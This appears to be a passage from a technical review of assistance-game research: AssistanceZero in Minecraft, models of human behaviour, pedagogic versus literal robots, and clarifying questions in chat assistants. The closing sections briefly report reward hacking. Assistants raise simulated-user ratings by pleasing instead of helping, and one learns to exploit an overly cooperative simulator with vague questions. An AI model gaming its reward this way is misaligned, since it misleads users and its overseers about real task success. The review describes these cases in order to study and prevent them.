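- a probability for each possible human action.

Before each move during training, the program simulates many possible continuations. In each simulation it chooses the assistant action with the highest value of

Q(h, aᴿ) + c π(aᴿ | h) √N(h) / (1 + N(h, aᴿ))

where Q is the average result of the action so far, π is the network's probability for it, N counts earlier visits and c sets the amount of exploration. It then draws a human action from the network's prediction, works out the next state and estimates the reward by averaging over possible houses:

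R̂ = Σ_θ p̂(θ | h′) R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)

Here h′ is the history after both actions. The sum has 10⁴⁰⁰ terms, but the reward for placing a block depends only on what belongs at that location. If the network gives planks a probability of 0.7 there, placing planks has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. When the simulation reaches a new history, the network estimates the remaining reward, and the program updates the averages along the path.

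Scoring the two players' actions with different predictions of θ makes the estimates less noisy. The human's action is evidence about θ, so the program scores it with the prediction made afterwards. The assistant chose its action without seeing θ, so that action adds no evidence and the program can score it with the prediction from before the move. The average is the same, but the assistant's score no longer varies with the simulated human action.

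In AssistanceZero's search, the human follows a fixed model that the network only has to imitate. In the adapted POMCP of Malik and colleagues, the simulated human instead chooses actions based on estimated values that depend on the robot's plan.

After a batch of games, training moves the action probabilities towards the choices of the search, and the value estimate towards the reward the players went on to earn. Training also fits the other two outputs to the true houses and the human's actual moves. At every step, the true house provides a correct answer for each of 1,100 locations, far more information than one noisy reward. A further loss term keeps the predictions from changing too quickly, since the network otherwise overfits to the most recent houses.

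The table gives the results on houses the assistants had not seen in training, with a simulated human that imitates people. A human action is placing or breaking a block.

| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| … and rewarded only for its own actions | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
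| … and an extra term for correct blocks | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, no search after training | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

With AssistanceZero, the simulated human takes 21 per cent fewer actions and more of the house gets built. Turning off the search after training makes no difference, so the advantage over PPO doesn't come from extra computation during play. Memory is essential, however. In a separate test, a version without it made slightly more mistakes than useful changes.

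### Where the human model comes from

An assistance POMDP is only as realistic as its human policy. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people playing 18 games, half alone and half with an experienced player as the assistant, and compared eight models of the human. Two were trained to maximise reward, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero. Three were trained to imitate the recordings, and three used piKL, a tree search that starts from an imitation model and so favours moves that are both useful and humanlike.

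The next table covers the two reward-based models and the versions of the other models that used all 18 games. Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts people's actions when they build alone.

| Human model | Cross-entropy | House completed after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
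| piKL | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

A cross-entropy of 1.98, measured in natural logarithms, means that the model typically gives a person's next action a probability of about 14 per cent. PPO typically gives it a probability of about one in 200,000. The reward-based models also build much faster than people do, while small errors accumulate in the imitation model and slow it down.

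Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each of the eight human models and tested each assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with the reward-based models did worst, and those trained with the piKL models did best overall. This is direct evidence against assuming a perfectly rational human, as the exact planners do, at least when training an assistant for this task.

Laidlaw and colleagues also used the piKL model to compare AssistanceZero with an assistant trained the way companies begin to train chatbots. This assistant first learned to predict a builder's moves without seeing the blueprint, and then to imitate the experienced player's help. It built 2.9 per cent of the house, compared with 26 per cent for AssistanceZero. However, it had only nine recorded games of expert help to imitate, so the comparison doesn't show what imitation could achieve with plenty of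 data. They did not test full reinforcement learning from human feedback, because people would find it hard to judge a single step to the left or right.

### Sixteen people, five houses each

In the human study, each of the 16 participants built the same house five times, the first for practice. They then built it once alone and once each with the imitation-trained assistant, AssistanceZero and an experienced human player. The order varied between people to balance out the effects of practice. Participants didn't know which assistant they were working with.

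Participants placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05 in a one-sided test). They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human player. Several were impressed by how it handled corrections. If it had built a wall too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

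This evidence is stronger than the simulations, but it comes from a favourable case. The participants had an exact blueprint, whereas people who ask for help often have only a rough idea of what they want. They also built only one house with each assistant, which gave them little time to learn how to guide it.

### A best response and not an optimal pair

AssistanceZero looks for the assistant's best response to one model of the human, so it can't find improvements that would require the human to build in a more informative order. Its neural network also isn't guaranteed to reach that best response, and no one knows how far 27 per cent is from the most an assistant could build.

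Laidlaw and colleagues blur this difference when they assume, for simplicity, that the human's action depends only on s and θ, and add that earlier results prove that an optimal human policy of this form exists. They cite Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, but the optimal human policy in that paper's corollary also depends on the robot's belief, as it does in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*.

A small example shows that the belief can matter. Let θ have four equally likely values. At every step the human sends message a or b, and the state s stays the same until the robot names a value and ends the game. Each step of waiting slightly reduces the reward. Two messages are enough if the first narrows θ down to two values and the second identifies which of the two is correct. But a human who looks only at s and θ must choose between a and b with the same probabilities at both steps, because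 neither s nor θ has changed. The robot could then tell all four values apart only by counting the a's and b's over many steps. Adding a step counter to the state would solve the problem in this example, but not in games where chance affects what the robot has learned by a given step.

The mistake has little effect on the experiments, because the algorithm needs the human policy to be fixed but doesn't need it to be optimal. The imitation models have a memory of the game so far, because Laidlaw and colleagues found that this improves predictions of people's actions.

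### When people don't teach

A robot trained on one kind of human will meet other kinds, so Malik and colleagues tested mismatched teams in a simulated cooking game with three ingredients and four recipes. The humans in the game either taught the robot, as in the optimal pair, or acted like expert demonstrators. Some of each kind also made random mistakes, which gave four types of human. Each robot's plan assumed one of these types. The table shows how often each team made the right dish.

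| Actual human | Robot expects a flawless teacher | Robot expects an error-prone teacher | Robot expects a flawless expert | Robot expects an error-prone expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawless teacher | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Error-prone teacher | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| Flawless expert | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Error-prone expert | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

Averaged over the four robots, teams with a human who taught succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time, whether or not the human made mistakes. Teams with an expert demonstrator succeeded about 70 per cent of the time if the expert was flawless and about 40 per cent if not. The robot's expectations mattered much less. Averaged over the four humans, three of the robots succeeded about 76 per cent of the time and the fourth 66 per cent. Even a robot that expected a flawless expert always made the right dish when paired with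 a flawless teacher. In this game, nearly all the benefit of the optimal pair comes from the human's behaviour, which programmers don't control.

Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study to test whether people teach. Twelve people, ten of them with a technical background, cooked with one robot that expected teaching and one that expected expert demonstrations. The robot that expected teaching did better over all the games, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). It was clearly better only in the games with five recipes, which each participant played once with each robot. Ten of the twelve participants preferred it.

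The experimenters told participants which robot was the "student" and which the "observer", so the study doesn't show that people teach a robot without being prompted. But many participants said they behaved much the same way with both. One picked ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible, whichever robot was helping.

### Should the robot expect to be taught?

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, argue that it is safer for a robot not to expect teaching. A literal human, H₀, acts like an expert demonstrator, and a literal robot, R₀, is the best response to H₀. A pedagogic human, H₁, does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does, and a pragmatic robot, R₁, is the best response to H₁. In any game with a shared reward,

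J(H₁, R₁) ≥ J(H₁, R₀) ≥ J(H₀, R₀) ≥ J(H₀, R₁)

The proof takes each inequality in turn. R₁ is the best response to H₁, so replacing it with R₀ can't help. By definition, H₁ does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does. R₀ is the best response to H₀, so replacing it with R₁ can't help either. Misreading a literal human as a teacher is therefore at least as bad as misreading a teacher as a literal human.

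The block-building task from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* illustrates the inequalities with numbers. Suppose again that the robot initially assigns the wide shape a probability of 0.2. A literal robot then always completes the tall shape, so it earns an average of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 with either human. The pragmatic robot earns 2 with a pedagogic human. But it always puts its block at the side, so with a literal human who wants the tall shape, it goes wrong whenever that human also starts at the side, which happens half the time. Its average with a literal human is therefore 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2.

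The pragmatic robot gains 0.4 if the human teaches and loses 0.4 if not, so it is the better choice if more than half of all people teach. The inequalities don't determine which robot to build, because they compare mismatches with different humans, and the designer chooses only the robot.

Milli and Dragan examined this with recordings of 60 people from an earlier experiment. Each person walked across a grid with tiles of three colours, and each colour was either safe or lost the person two points. Some people were paid only for their own points. Others were also paid for the points a learner would score after watching them, which gave them a reason to teach. The robots then had to infer which of the eight possible combinations of safe and dangerous colours was correct.

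As the inequalities predict, the pragmatic robot did worst with people who weren't trying to teach. More surprisingly, the literal robot did slightly better, though not significantly, even with people who were trying to teach. The pragmatic robot used a model of teaching that cognitive scientists had fitted to these same recordings, and it did better than the literal robot when simulated teachers followed that model exactly.

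Part of the explanation is that people differ. Of those with a reason to teach, only 70 per cent fitted the teaching model better than the literal one. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mix of people, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. At 90 per cent, the pragmatic robot would still have beaten the literal one, so real people must also depart from the model in ways that nobody has identified.

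A better model of people might seem to be the remedy, but one that predicts behaviour better can be worse for inferring θ. Milli and Dragan prove this with nine observations of three behaviours:

| | Behaviour 1 | Behaviour 2 | Behaviour 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with θ₁ | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| People with θ₂ | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Model A matches these frequencies exactly. Model B is the same for θ₁, but for θ₂ it swaps the frequencies of behaviours 2 and 3. Model A makes the nine observations four times as probable. Now suppose that a robot starts with equal probabilities for θ₁ and θ₂ and has to infer θ from the behaviour. Behaviours 1 and 3 identify θ under both models, so only behaviour 2 makes a difference. Model A leaves the robot at 50–50, while model B gives θ₂ a probability of 2/3, which is exactly its share among the three people who behaved this way. The probability of getting all nine right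 is 1/8 with model A and 4/27, or about 0.15, with model B. (The paper prints a lower figure for model B, apparently because of a wrong exponent.)

The problem in this example comes from the robot's prior, since twice as many people have θ₂ as θ₁. With the correct prior, model A would do just as well as model B. In general, though, an imperfect model can score well by predicting how common each behaviour is overall, which does nothing to distinguish one θ from another. In the Minecraft results, for example, the imitation model predicted people's actions slightly better than piKL, but piKL produced better assistants. Testing the assistants themselves, as Laidlaw and colleagues did, is therefore a better way to choose a human model than comparing predictions.

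*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* offers a different reply to Milli and Dragan. Lazarski and Fisac argue that a pragmatic robot, whether or not its model of the human is accurate, responds more to what the human does and so leaves the human more control over the outcome. In the block-building task, only the pragmatic robot lets a person get either shape by choosing where to start.

This is a real advantage if people can see what the robot does and try again. In Milli and Dragan's data they couldn't, because each demonstration ended before any robot responded. Lazarski and Fisac report no tests with people. An experiment in which the same people work with both robots over many rounds would address both arguments. The 2018 pilot study was too short for that because people played only one game per robot at each difficulty.

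A robot that knows the goal can also fail if it misjudges how a person will use its help. In *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Dieckow and Murena study assistants that can only make suggestions, which the user may reject. They show that suggesting the best action for the task can leave people worse off than no help. This could happen, for example, when someone accepts the first step of a plan they can't finish.

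### Assistants that hold a conversation

Chatbots also face a hidden θ, since people rarely state everything they want. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) gave language models part of a person's goal in a block-stacking task, such as putting block 5 on block 1, and withheld the rest. None of the models asked a clarifying question on its own.

Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how an assistance game could train a chatbot to do so. The messages would be the actions, and θ would be a written description of a task. One language model would simulate the user, and another, which can see θ, would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. For a programming assistant, θ could be a set of tests that the code must pass. If the user can't see some of the tests, the assistant gains nothing by making faulty code look right.

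*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) develops a formal version. Its "conversational assistance game" ends with a reward that depends on θ, minus penalties for making the user read questions, write answers or receive the wrong help. A language model with a fixed policy takes the user's role, so the game is again an assistance POMDP. Suppose the right help is worth 1, the wrong help is worth 0, and asking a question that would reveal the user's intention subtracts 0.1. An assistant that is 70 per cent sure of the intention should ask, because asking yields 0.9 and helping immediately yields 0.7 on average. If it is 95 per cent sure, it should help without asking, because 0.95 is more than 0.9.

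Other projects train the assistant by reinforcement learning against a simulated user, which amounts to the same problem when the reward depends on the user's hidden goal. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), every assistant trained this way did better than the untrained model. But the reward was the simulated user's average rating of the replies rather than success at the hidden task. An assistant can raise such ratings by pleasing the user without helping, and a reward based on θ is meant to remove that incentive.

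The simulated user is the weak point, as the human model was in Minecraft. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) warns that an assistant trained with a role-playing language model may adapt to that model's narrow range of behavior and then fail with real people. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes a simulated user that was too cooperative. It revealed the next part of its hidden goal in response to any vague question, such as whether there was anything else to add. The assistant soon learned to ask only vague questions, so the researchers had to train it with a stricter simulated user.
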